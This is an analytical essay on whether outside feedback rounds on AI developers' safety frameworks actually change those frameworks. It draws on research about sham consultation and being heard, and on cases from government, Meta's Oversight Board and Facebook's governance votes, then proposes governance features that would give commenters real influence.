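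Stelling and colleagues found that two companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it might give such teams unredacted documents. It also dropped specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The timing is suspicious, but xAI could have concluded that the thresholds were badly designed, and outsiders can't tell whether it did because it gave no clear reasons.

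The third version of Google DeepMind's framework changed a threshold from doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research to "substantially accelerating" it from historical rates. It also removed the names of the internal councils responsible for decisions and let the company consider competitors' risks when deciding whether to release a model. By contrast, the researchers credited Anthropic with explaining its February rewrite at length, even though that rewrite removed the most prominent commitment.

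Independent oversight was mostly missing. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior risk officer was 0%. Only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25% for a board committee that oversees risk. Anthropic was the only company with a clear oversight body outside the board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust. All twelve scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, though Anthropic's 2026 policy has since given reviewers some of that freedom. At most of these companies, then, no one independent of management had a documented right to ask why executives had rejected an outsider's objection.

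### Selective replies and unexplained refusals

If no one can demand an answer, a developer can publicise the comments it accepted and leave out the rest. Explaining a refusal takes work, invites further argument and may give critics or lawyers something to quote later. Announcing an accepted suggestion has none of these drawbacks. We should therefore expect developers to leave most refusals unexplained in voluntary feedback rounds, especially refusals of demanding requests such as a duty to delay a model.

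Anthropic's changelog fits this pattern, as does the lack of response to Assembly North's recommendations. OpenAI's Model Spec survey is a counterexample, because the company published its refusals though no law required it to. However, refusing a request about a model's behaviour is probably easier than refusing one about a safety framework. Microsoft's revised code is the next case to watch. The prediction will look weak if Microsoft explains its refusals as fully as its concessions, especially on rules that would have been burdensome to accept.

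Researchers could also test the effect of SB 53 by comparing how often developers explained why they weakened commitments in framework revisions from before and after January 2026. If the law works, these explanations should become more common. The law gives developers no new reason to explain why they rejected a commenter's proposal, so those explanations should remain about as rare as before.

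## Why organisations hold empty consultations and how participants react

Consulting takes staff time and gives critics a text to attack. An organisation that has already decided, and has no duty to consult, could just publish its decision. If it invites comments anyway, it must expect to gain something other than advice. Social scientists have suggested several possible gains, based mostly on studies of schools, employers and American government agencies.

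### Ceremony and visible compliance

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations have many departments, policies and procedures that barely affect their daily work because society sees them as the mark of a properly run institution. Having them brings legitimacy and money, whether or not the procedures work. This added to the usual explanation, that formal procedures help large organisations coordinate.

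They expected this to matter most where outsiders can't easily judge what an organisation produces. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to tell whether a school has taught its pupils well. Safety frameworks are also hard to judge. If no disaster happens, outsiders can't tell whether the framework prevented one or the models were never that dangerous, so they look for signs of a responsible process, such as a consultation.

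A respected procedure can get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations often deal with this by "decoupling", which means keeping the procedure but letting the real work carry on separately. Managers leave goals vague and avoid measuring results. Hospitals, in their example, aim to treat patients instead of curing them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. A developer that decoupled its feedback round from its decisions might have one team reading comments and another setting capability thresholds, with little contact between them. (Meyer and Rowan were proposing a theory, and they illustrated it with examples like these without testing it.)

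Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, gave a related account in 1992 of how American employers responded to civil rights law. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains that the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant and how to measure it. Such an employer can create things an inspector will notice, such as a written policy or an equal-opportunity office, while its managers go on hiring much as before.

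This account doesn't explain why Microsoft and OpenAI asked for comments, because no law required them to, though they may have hoped to look good to future regulators. It fits much better with the contact channel that California now requires developers to provide, since a company could set one up and change nothing else.

### Absorbing critics and spotting opposition

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency set up in 1933 to develop a poor region of the American South. The agency promised grass-roots democracy but worked closely with powerful local farming interests. Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organisation protects itself by bringing potential opponents into its decision-making. Sometimes the newcomers get seats and responsibility but little power. The TVA's partners, however, gained real influence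 over its farm programme, so an organisation that absorbs its critics may have to give them some say in its decisions.

The book led other scholars to study organisations as places where interest groups struggle for power, according to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021). But the book covers only one agency, and a later history disputes it. According to Parker-Gwin's review, that history argues that Selznick made the way organisations develop look like evolution.

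An AI developer could try to co-opt critics by inviting them to private briefings or hiring them as reviewers. There is little sign that this has worked on METR, which got more access than before and still publicly disagreed with Anthropic in November about the automated-research threshold.

Political scientists Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast suggested in 1987 that American administrative procedures help elected politicians control agencies. An agency that must publish a proposal and wait for comments can't surprise Congress with a finished rule. Groups that dislike the proposal have time to complain to their representatives, so the representatives don't have to watch every agency themselves.

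At a developer, this early warning would benefit the executives and board, who learn who will object and how strongly. The consultation might not be empty, since fierce opposition could make them drop the plan. But they would be responding to the objectors' power to cause trouble, and a good argument from someone without that power would achieve nothing. Karnofsky reports that many readers of the private previews of Anthropic's February rewrite worried about how audiences would take it. This fits a consultation that served partly as early warning, though it may just reflect what those readers cared about.

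These motives should leave different traces, although each trace has an innocent explanation too.

| Reason for the round | What outsiders might see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony | The organiser announces how many people commented but never checks what changed | Counting comments is easier than tracing their effects |
| Visible compliance | A channel for comments appears just after a new law and copies its wording | The law led managers to change how they work |
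| Absorbing critics | Invited critics go quiet, though the text stays the same | The critics learned something that changed their minds |
| Early warning | The announcement and its timing change, but the rules do not | The rules were sound and people had misunderstood them |

### Staff who mean it

People can run an empty consultation without lying. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence and good faith produced by ceremony are "in no way fraudulent", and that committed employees often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

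Suppose a policy team runs a feedback round on a draft safety framework, reads 300 comments, and is persuaded by one that asks for a lower threshold. The team takes it to the executives, who settled the threshold with the product team months ago and refuse to reopen it. The policy team has no authority to change it. If the executives approved the round only because it would look good, the round was performative on their part, even though the team ran it sincerely.

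Commenters therefore learn little from how friendly or diligent the staff are. They would learn more by asking which parts of the draft are still open and who can change them. At Anthropic, for example, only two senior officers and the board can change the draft, so anyone else who promises to take comments seriously can only promise to read them.

Experts inside an organisation can face the same barrier. *They say they listen but do they really listen* (Creese, 2024) drew on instant-messaging exchanges with 28 doctors in Irish hospitals. The doctors felt unable to get evidence to management, and the barriers included "organisational deafness" and a disconnect between managers and frontline staff. Hospitals depend on their doctors' knowledge, but that evidently doesn't ensure that managers use it.

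### The benefits of being heard

Psychologists call the chance to state an opinion to a decision-maker "voice". In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some participants speak before an authority decided, let others speak only afterwards, and did not let the rest speak. According to Terwel's summary in *Origins and consequences of public trust* (2009), people who spoke before the decision judged the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards still judged it fairer than those who couldn't speak, even though nothing they said could affect the outcome.

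The usual explanation is that people value a chance to speak because they hope to get a better decision and because they take the invitation as a sign that the authority respects them. Speaking too late to affect the decision still satisfies the wish for respect. People may not even need to speak. In *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 undergraduates, having the chance to speak predicted how fair people thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not.

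Most people affected by a decision never comment on it, so their reaction to seeing others heard also matters. Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2010) studied this in three experiments about capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground. Leiden University students read that a board was advising the Dutch government on the technology, and learned whose opinions it had asked for. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the board and how willing they were to accept its advice. The averages below come from Terwel's thesis.

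| Experiment | Whom the board heard | Trust | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (40 students) | Environmental groups and industry | 4.71 | 5.62 |
| | Neither | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 2 (80 students) | Environmental groups and industry | 4.55 | 5.54 |
| | Environmental groups only | 3.72 | 4.59 |
| | Industry only | 3.52 | 4.54 |
| 3 (83 students), informed | Both groups and a sample of the public | 5.26 | 5.67 |
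| | Both groups only | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| 3, uninformed | Both groups and a sample of the public | 5.10 | 5.25 |
| | Both groups only | 4.98 | 5.20 |

In the first experiment, hearing from both groups raised trust and acceptance by about a point, whether the board then supported or opposed the technology. In the second, students trusted the board less if it had heard only one group. It made no real difference which one, although the Dutch public tends to trust environmental groups more than industry.

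In the third experiment, half the students read about the technology and the other half read an unrelated text about the Dutch climate. Only the informed students reacted to whether the board had asked the public. They also felt more strongly than the others that the public should have a say (4.11 versus 3.42). Terwel suggested that knowing about an issue makes people more aware of how many interests are at stake.

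In the first two experiments, nobody told the students what the board had done with the opinions it collected. The board gained their trust by listening, without showing that it had considered what it heard, which is what an organiser of a performative consultation would hope for. But these were students at a single university rating a board they had just read about, and they had no time to find out whether it had ignored everyone.

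A fair procedure helps an organisation most when its decision is about to disappoint people. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed 45 independent samples and found that the fairness of a procedure was more strongly linked to people's reactions when the outcome was bad. *Losers’ Consent in Changing Welfare States* found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, using three rounds of surveys about welfare services. Poor results did less damage to people's political trust when people felt they could have a say.

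### When people stop believing the invitation

Consultation can also backfire. People who speak up and then see no improvement may be more dissatisfied than if nobody had asked them, presumably because the invitation raised their hopes. Researchers call this the frustration effect and associate it with Robert Folger, whose 1977 work helped establish the term "voice" in this field. For a long time psychologists assumed that such effects were rare.

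More recent work covers "pseudo voice", in which a manager asks for opinions without intending to consider them. Leiden Psychology Blog's *Perceptions of pseudovoice* applied the term to Dutch referendums because the government could easily ignore the results. That application is too broad, since ministers who are free to ignore a vote may still intend to consider it. The referendums were tokenistic because voters had no assurance that the government would heed the results, but they were not necessarily performative.

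Organisational psychologists studied the effects of pseudo voice at a Dutch healthcare institution by surveying employees, 137 of whom responded out of 325 invited. The employees rated how much say they had, how far their manager disregarded their input, how often they spoke up, and how much conflict there was in their team. Employees with more say generally spoke up more, and those who spoke up more reported less conflict. But the link between having a say and speaking up was weaker among employees who thought their manager disregarded their input (interaction coefficient −0.21, p = 0.015).

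The psychologists concluded that pseudo voice, or asking for opinions insincerely, makes employees fall silent and quarrel with one another, but their data support a weaker claim. Employees rated their managers' disregard at only 2.08 out of 7 on average, so most of them thought their managers did listen, and the survey can't show much about a blatant sham. Having a say was associated with less conflict, but the link was statistically detectable only where disregard was 2.47 or lower. That suggests the benefits of asking fade as people come to doubt the manager, but not that asking insincerely is worse than not asking. Silence could also lead to disregard, because employees who rarely speak up give their manager little to consider.

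Fourteen managers answered the same questions and rated their own disregard at 2.50, slightly higher than their staff did. They may have been ignoring more than their staff realised, although fourteen people are too few to be sure.

The psychologists also argued that pseudo voice might work for a single decision but would fail if a manager kept using it, because employees would notice. They thought employees might suspect it even where it didn't exist if nobody explained how their input had been used. They tested neither idea, but *How difficulties in upward vertical voice lead to lateral voice*, a study of one hospital in China, lends them some support. Staff there were reluctant to speak to managers partly because managers had not responded in the past, and they turned to their colleagues instead.

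These results are consistent with each other if people react to what they believe about the invitation. The late speakers in the 1990 experiment spoke after the authority had decided, so they had no reason to feel misled about their influence. Terwel's students never learned how the board used what it heard. The healthcare employees, by contrast, had worked at their institution for more than eleven years on average, long enough to see what happened to earlier suggestions.

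Being heard makes a process seem fairer, but the benefit shrinks once people think the listening is fake. Discovering a sham plausibly also lowers trust in the organiser, though the evidence is thinner because the healthcare survey didn't measure trust. *The influence of participation in civic spaces on perceived political trust* examined two Dutch cases and found that trust depended on both how the government responded and what citizens had expected. A developer that has already decided would therefore probably do better to say so and ask for reactions than to present a settled text as open.

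### Why satisfied participants prove little

If most commenters tell a developer that its consultation was fair, that doesn't show that they influenced anything. In the 1990 experiment, people rated the process as fairer when they had a chance to speak, even though the decision had already been made. Conversely, a commenter who asked for five changes and got one may be annoyed, despite having changed the text more than a satisfied commenter who got none.

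*Is Satisfaction Success?* (Coglianese, 2002) points out that measuring satisfaction also leaves out everyone who doesn't take part. This is a bigger problem if a developer holds several rounds. If 60 of 100 commenters are satisfied with the first round and 30 of the 40 dissatisfied ones don't come back, satisfaction rises from 60% to 86% even if everyone who returns feels the same as before, and the developer could publish this as an improvement.

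Satisfaction is also poor evidence that a policy is good. Coglianese's *Satisfaction Is Not the Same as Policy Success*, in The Regulatory Review, describes how the EPA brought together car makers, oil companies and environmental groups in the early 1990s to negotiate standards for cleaner petrol. All of them signed the agreement, but MTBE, a key additive, later leaked into groundwater across the country. California's restructuring of its electricity market in the same decade also satisfied the main players. The compromise capped retail prices but let wholesale prices float, which proved disastrous when wholesale prices rose.

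The participants in these cases had plenty of influence, so the failures aren't evidence about sham consultation. They show that people can be happy with both the process and the result and still be wrong. Coglianese added that when the businesses a rule is meant to restrain come away satisfied, the rule may be too weak. Satisfaction surveys can still help an organiser run better meetings. But the National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation* warned that the research literature may also be biased in favour of participation.

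### A prediction about experts who get no answer

A developer's first feedback round will probably earn it some goodwill just for asking. If it holds further rounds and keeps leaving substantive requests unanswered, the best-informed commenters will probably be the first to stop taking part.

Specialists have the most to lose by continuing to take part. An expert in model security may spend several days on a comment, while a member of the public could write one in ten minutes. Specialists can also compare the draft with the final text and see that nothing has changed, and they can take their criticism elsewhere, such as to journals, newspapers and legislators' offices. Terwel's third experiment weakly supports the idea that informed people care more about how an organisation consults, though it studied students who had read one short text.

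Some experts have good reasons to keep taking part. They may want access to unreleased models, or think a small chance of improving a dangerous company's rules is worth a few days' work. Organisations that exist to scrutinise AI developers may keep commenting so that nobody can say they failed to object. If most experts think this way, the prediction that they will stop taking part will be wrong.

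The total number of comments would be a poor test of whether experts are still taking part. A developer might receive 1,000 comments in its first round, 60 of them from specialists, and 1,500 in its third, only 15 of them from specialists. A fall in expert comments is also hard to interpret. *Linking Decision-Making Procedures to Decision Acceptance and Citizen Voice* (Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2018) found that people were least inclined to voice opposition when a decision-making process was fair and transparent, so some experts may stop writing because they are content.

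To test the prediction, researchers would need records from at least three rounds that show who commented, what they asked for, and whether the developer accepted the request, refused it with reasons or left it unanswered. Coders who don't know what happened to each comment could rate how much expertise it showed. The researchers could then compare how many commenters in each group came back, and ask the others why they stopped. They should also check whether the experts who stopped commenting took the same criticism elsewhere.

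People who write better comments may be more likely both to get an answer and to return whether or not they get one. A developer that rejects suggestions could control for this by choosing at random which of those commenters receive a personal explanation. The prediction fails if experts who get no answer return as often as experts who get a reasoned refusal, or if ignored experts drop out no faster than other ignored commenters.

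No AI developer is known to have held three open rounds of consultation on a safety framework, so these records don't exist yet. Microsoft could start collecting them for behaviour specifications if it invites comments on its revised code and records who comments again.

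## Whether evidence from government carries over to AI companies

Most of the evidence so far comes from government agencies, town councils and hospitals. A finding from them applies to an AI developer only if its cause is also present at the developer. American agencies answer comments partly because they fear losing in court, and a developer has no such fear. But agencies also resist late changes because their staff have put years of work into a proposal, and a company's staff can become just as attached to a draft.

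### How a developer's position differs

People whose comments the EPA ignores can sue, complain to Congress or vote for a different president, whereas people ignored by an AI developer can cancel a subscription. This weaker recourse reduces both the influence of comments and the pressure on developers to answer them. The one advantage is that a developer can accept a comment that calls for major changes without having to restart the consultation.

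Competition makes demanding requests harder to grant, because a developer that tightens its framework may slow down only itself.

Frequent revisions make small corrections easier, because a comment that comes too late for one version can go into the next a few weeks later. They also wear outsiders out. A specialist might spend a week studying a threshold and then find that the company has replaced it.

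Secret evidence mostly hurts outsiders. A commenter may ask for a safeguard that unpublished tests have shown staff is pointless, and the staff can't explain why. The staff can also use secrecy as an excuse to dismiss a comment that is right.

Few people outside the companies can judge a threshold for automated research. This gives them some influence, because a developer that ignores them has hardly anyone else to ask. But some depend on developers for contracts, future jobs or access to models, so they have a reason to keep their criticism mild.

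Employees and investors can put pressure on a company from within. An employee who agrees with an outside comment can argue for it in internal meetings. The Spanish councils were far more likely to carry out proposals that their own politicians and officials supported, so support from inside an AI company probably matters a great deal too. Investors could push either way, depending on whether they worry more about lawsuits or about a competitor's next model.

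Overall, these differences weaken outsiders, except when their request is small or someone inside the company already wants it.

### Advice after the main choice

Of the reasons officials have for resisting late changes, only the legal risk disappears in a company.

Meta's experience with its Oversight Board shows that late advice may achieve little. The Board began work in 2020 and hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its recommendations about the rules do not. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, which let users add context to other people's posts. Meta did not consult the Board about this, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'*. Later that year it asked the Board about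 expanding the notes to other countries, but only about which countries to leave out and how to weigh the reasons for leaving them out.

The Board replied in March 2026 with a 15,000-word opinion. It advised against introducing the notes in countries with high polarisation, long conflicts or a history of organised disinformation. It also said repeatedly that the notes should not replace fact-checking, though Meta had not asked about that. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* classed the company's response as "implementing in part". Meta promised to consider the Board's criteria and keep the Board informed, but did not rule out any country.

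In September Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, and said it would consider phasing out its fact-checkers there once the notes were working well. The International Fact-Checking Network objected that Nicaragua, El Salvador, Ecuador and Venezuela had the problems the Board had warned about, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*. Meta can still follow the Board's advice, because users don't see the notes during the tests and the fact-checkers are still working. So far, however, Meta has promised the Board updates but has not visibly changed direction.

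This fits the prediction about timing, though Meta might have rejected the same advice a year earlier. Frequent revisions don't clearly make the prediction less applicable to AI developers. They make it easier to fix a definition, but not to reverse a public decision such as dropping the pause commitment.

### Who gets a hearing inside AI companies

The main study of how AI companies involve outsiders, *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), is now several years old. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London directly invited 47 people and interviewed twelve between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at AI companies, from start-ups to large firms, and three were outside experts on public participation. Many of those who agreed were already interested in the subject, so the interviews should have been a good way to find examples of participation.

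Most interviewees could name methods but had little direct experience of them. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, usually specialists rather than the general public, and usually about a product's design or usability.

The interviewees described several obstacles to participation. It took time and money, and its value was hard to quantify. Nobody was clearly responsible for it, so the few people who tried it worked in isolation. Some interviewees worried about exploiting the participants, especially people from marginalised groups. Companies had little reason to publish what they had done, and one interviewee thought the details might be commercially sensitive. General-purpose models were also hard to ask the public about, because they have no single use that people can picture. One interviewee recalled that a discussion of the benefits and harms of AI models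 lacked focus, and that the company did not think it had a useful impact. American officials made much the same complaint about comments on rules they had not yet drafted.

One employee of a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. If the story is accurate, the company wanted support for a conclusion it had already reached. But a single anecdote is not evidence of how common this was.

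These interviews covered products and research, and ended before any developer had published a safety framework. OpenAI's survey and Microsoft's public consultation suggest that companies have since become more willing to ask for outside views. The preference for specialists has probably lasted, because specialists give staff input they can use, and when evidence is secret, the few with access to it are even more useful.

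In government, the same combination of expertise and private access helps business commenters. The comparison with AI companies needs some adjustment, because a developer both writes its framework and has to follow it. Companies met the EPA 84 times before it proposed a rule. Their nearest equivalent at a developer is its own product team, which can talk to the policy team every day and never needs to submit a comment. Outside businesses may therefore have less influence than they do in government, and critics would compete mainly with people inside the company.

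Organisations that depend on a company sometimes still criticise it. Meta has committed money to the Oversight Board's trust to keep the Board running through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). Yet in October the Oversight Board (2026) publicly criticised Meta for "recurring enforcement failures" around elections and for still having no public measures of how well its election work was going, which the Board had requested after Brazil's 2022 election. METR also published its disagreement with Anthropic. But both are established organisations, and the Board's money goes through a trust. A lone researcher who needs a developer's permission to test its next model is in a much weaker position to criticise it.

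### Rules that a company can repeal

In 2009 Facebook gave its users a procedure that was more generous, on paper, than American notice and comment. *A Democracy called Facebook?* (Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos) reports that the company had changed its terms of service so that it could keep using people's information for advertising after they left. After widespread protests, Facebook (2009) promised to give users 30 days to comment on the new documents, publish a summary of the most common and significant comments, and respond to them "where appropriate". Users could also vote, and the result would be binding if more than 30% of active users took part. Decisions about products were excluded.

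Facebook held a vote on later proposals only if users posted 7,000 comments. Between 2009 and 2012 it put forward twelve drafts and held three votes.

| Vote | What voters chose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 74.3% supported the new documents, including the voting system | Facebook adopted them |
| June 2012 | 86.9% opposed changes to its policies | Facebook adopted them |
| December 2012 | 88% opposed changes that included abolishing the votes | Facebook adopted them |

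Turnout in Facebook's site governance votes never exceeded 0.4%. By the last vote, Facebook had more than a billion users, so a binding result needed about 318 million voters, and 668,872 took part. During one of the 2012 votes, a commentator at the Oxford Internet Institute pointed out that Facebook notified only the 2 million people who followed its governance page. Even if all of them had voted, the result would not have been binding. In December 2012, Facebook told users about the vote by email and in their news feeds, according to *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012). Some users complained that the message had gone to a spam folder.

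Facebook had reasonable grounds to change the comment rule or the turnout threshold. A tiny, self-selected group of voters can't speak for a billion people. The 7,000-comment rule also encouraged campaigners to have their supporters post identical text, and Facebook complained that it rewarded quantity over quality, according to AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). Neither problem explains why users should lose the vote altogether, especially as it had never forced Facebook to do anything it opposed.

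The comments may have had some effect. Schrage wrote that users' comments, together with discussions with regulators, had led to clarifications and revisions, such as new wording about sharing data with affiliated companies. Engelmann and colleagues thought the comments had little or no influence on the decisions. Both could be right if users obtained clearer wording while Facebook kept its main choices, which would fit the pattern in government. Schrage did not say which changes came from users and which from the regulators, who had far more power over the company.

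The most important difference from government is that Facebook could end the procedure itself. An American agency can't abolish its duty to take comments, because Congress imposed it. Facebook had no legal duty to hold votes, so it could propose ending them, lose the vote by a large margin and end them anyway without breaking its own rules. It also cut the comment period for some proposals from thirty days to seven or fourteen. A developer that promises in its framework to consult outsiders could likewise withdraw the promise, unless someone else has to agree first.

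### Answering without a court

Meta's arrangement with the Oversight Board has lasted longer. Meta promises to respond publicly to each recommendation within 60 days, and it had answered 326 by the end of 2025. Its answer on Community Notes came 71 days after the Board's opinion, according to the dates on Meta's page. The table shows the 24 recommendations that Meta first answered between January 1 and August 7, 2026, counted from Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*.

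| Meta's latest answer | Recommendations | Complete by August 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing fully | 4 | 1 |
| Implementing in part | 11 | 2 |
| Assessing feasibility | 3 | 0 |
| Work Meta already does | 4 | No further updates |
| No further action | 2 | No further updates |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* says the company has committed to implementing, or to exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80% of the 326 recommendations. By that measure, it accepted 18 of the 24 in the table, or 75%, although it had fully completed only one. Some of its answers were only hours or weeks old, so the completed share should rise, but Meta can explore the feasibility of a recommendation without ever implementing it. Meta (2022) gave the equivalent figure as 75%, while the Board counted 27% of its recommendations as fully or partly implemented that year, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta paid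 more attention to the oversight board in the third quarter*.

The gap seems to have narrowed. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) described a continuing rise in full or partial implementation, which the Board checked against published information. A blog post, Mr Branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), reports that by December 2025 the Board put the share implemented at 75% of more than 300 recommendations, which probably includes partial implementation.

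Partial implementation can mean very little. The Board wanted Meta to ensure that its new research library properly replaced CrowdTangle, a tool researchers and journalists had used to study posts. The Board said it would consider this done when a survey showed that at least 75% of users could continue their research. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta marked the recommendation as partly implemented and complete. It cited improvements to the library and conversations with users, but gave no survey result.

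Other recommendations did change the substance of the rules. Meta stopped automatically banning the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", when used to refer to individuals on its list of dangerous people.

Meta's responses to its Oversight Board show that a company can answer its critics regularly, and publish its refusals, without a court forcing it to. This counts against the prediction that developers will leave most refusals unexplained. But Meta promised in advance to answer the Board, which also has staff to follow up and sets a test for whether Meta has done what it asked. A member of the public who comments on a safety framework has none of these advantages.

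### Publicity in place of a judge

Bad publicity might give a developer another reason to respond. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would need a federal court's approval to block a dangerous model, and could do so only if the model posed an imminent risk of very serious harm. The draft would also override some state laws on AI. Safety advocates called it weaker than a bill already before Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic told lawmakers within four days that it would rewrite the part about state laws, whose wording it called "not precise enough".

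Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, also published a reply to the main criticisms. He promised to clarify that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the harm thresholds for blocking a model, which came from California law. He defended the role of the courts and offered further discussion. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Anthropic was offering marginal fixes and had missed the central problem. Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to stop a model before arguing about it in court.

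The episode shows that public criticism can get a developer to answer specific objections and promise changes within days. The promised change may well be substantive, since it could affect what states are allowed to do, although Anthropic presented it as a clarification.

Anthropic's promise to revise its bill is much weaker evidence about feedback rounds on safety frameworks. Anthropic can't pass a law by itself, and its critics could lobby the same members of Congress, so it had a practical reason to win them over. It can adopt a new framework without a vote by anyone outside the company. It also didn't invite public comments on the bill, which outsiders saw only because someone leaked it. Cimino called the text "discussion language", so Anthropic might have revised it anyway. A promise to revise also doesn't guarantee that the new version will satisfy anyone.

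Publicity also works unevenly. Reporters can easily explain that a safety company wants to make dangerous models harder to block, but they would have more trouble interesting readers in a footnote about which employees a security standard covers. Some companies can also put up with bad press for years. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed said that five years of headlines about the technology industry had not affected share prices or revenue.

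### Goodwill from asking

The psychology of being heard should carry over more easily than the law, since people can feel respected or cheated by a company as well as by a government. When Facebook announced its new procedure in 2009, Simon Davies of the campaign group Privacy International called it "an unprecedented action" but warned that the details would matter. Julius Harper, who had helped lead the protests against the new terms, thought the decision should go far in restoring trust. Facebook chose these quotations for its own press release, but both men had reason to be suspicious, and they responded this way before anyone had voted.

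The mood had changed by the final vote. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments posted around that time. In many of them, users opposed the changes, complained that nobody had told them about the vote or demanded to move it to a website outside Facebook's control. But more people voted than in either of the earlier votes. People who distrust a process may still take part when they have something to lose, which in this case was the ability to vote on future changes.

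None of this shows whether ignored experts leave first, because the researchers did not track individual commenters or their expertise. AI specialists may also behave differently from Facebook users, since they can benefit from staying on good terms with a developer even when it ignores their advice.

### Whether companies owe the public a say

A defender of the developers could reject the comparison with government. Governments consult citizens because they can force citizens to obey, and because citizens are entitled to a say in how their government treats them. A safety framework binds only the company that wrote it. Legislators set minimum standards for airline maintenance and inspectors check that airlines meet them, so we don't expect an airline to hold a public vote on its maintenance manual. On this view, the public should influence AI companies by electing people who pass good laws,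 and developers should spend their limited time with experts who can find mistakes. METR had seen the private version of Anthropic's report, so it could tell that the public version understated the acceleration of Anthropic's research, which members of the public could not have discovered by commenting.

Expert review finds technical faults better than open comment does, and a company doesn't owe the public a vote on every internal policy. Facebook's experience also shows that mass participation can easily turn into copied messages, some based on mistaken ideas about the law.

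But the risks of a severe failure fall largely on outsiders. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a criminal created with a model's help may never have used the model, accepted its terms or owned shares in the company. Experts can estimate how likely a disaster is, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk other people should accept. The airline comparison is also weaker than it looks, because aviation regulators approve how airlines maintain their aircraft, while California lets AI developers write their own frameworks and then holds them to what they wrote. A developer's framework therefore sets some of the requirements that a public rule would set in aviation.

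That gives outsiders a good claim to be heard on the level of risk, although not necessarily through a feedback round. They might do better to press for legislation. What a company owes the public is a separate question from how its consultations work. A round that opens after the main decision will probably fail in much the same way whether the company was obliged to hold it or volunteered.

### How well each prediction carries over

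The grades below refer to feedback rounds on safety frameworks. Hardly any of these rounds have been public, so even the best-supported predictions rely on evidence from other kinds of company policy.

| Prediction | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Late comments mostly produce clarifications and seldom reverse the main choice | Carries over | Staff still have work and internal bargains to protect, and Meta and Facebook kept their main choices |
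| Specific, cheap requests from experts with access do best | Carries over | Companies prefer specialists, and secret evidence makes access more valuable |
| Requests to tighten limits do worst | Unknown | The government findings conflict, and developers rarely publish the requests they refused |
| Without a legal duty to answer, developers leave most refusals unexplained | Carries over in weaker form | Meta and OpenAI have published refusals voluntarily, but a company can withdraw a promise to answer |
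| Being asked earns some goodwill at first | Carries over in weaker form | Facebook won early praise, but specialists may be harder to please than the students in the experiments |
| Experts who get no answer are the first to leave | Unknown | Nobody has followed the same commenters through several rounds, and access may keep experts involved |

A developer can lose a lot by granting requests to tighten limits, but employees who want stronger safeguards can use an outside request to support their case. The judgement on these requests is cautious because nobody has measured how often those employees succeed.

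## Governance features that would give a feedback round real influence

A developer can give outsiders real influence over its safety framework and still make the final decision itself. It would need to ask before deciding, show people the evidence, answer them, and let someone outside management step in if it fails to. The table lists eight features for doing this, in the order a round would use them. "Direct" means that researchers have seen results in places with or without the feature. "Inferred" means that the feature addresses a known failure, but nobody has measured whether it works. All the direct evidence comes from government.

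| Feature | Failure it should prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| List of open questions | People spend their time on points the company has settled | Inferred from research on how agencies write rules |
| Draft before adoption | Comments come too late to change the main choice | Direct, but with no matched comparison: US agencies changed 31 of 77 rules that they opened to comment only after issuing them |
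| Enough evidence to judge the draft | Commenters don't know what the company knows | Inferred, with some support from METR's reviews |
| Paid time for commenters without resources | Only rich organisations send expert comments | Partly direct: Spanish councils were likelier to carry out proposals from well-supported processes |
| Reasoned response | The company announces its concessions and ignores other requests | Inferred |
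| Body outside management that can send the text back | Nobody can make the company answer | Direct for courts, inferred for a company's trustees |
| Fresh round after substantive changes | The company adds rules that nobody has commented on | Inferred from American law |
| Later audit of promises | The company accepts a request and never acts on it | Inferred from Spanish councils and Meta |

### Open questions and an early draft

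A developer could publish a list of open questions so that people know where a comment could still matter. For each question, it would name the options it is considering and the person who will choose between them. It would also say what it has already settled, so that anyone who objects to a settled point can go to the board or a legislator instead of spending a week on a comment that can't change the decision. The list takes a few hours to write. The main drawback is that executives would find it embarrassing to admit in public which points they have closed.

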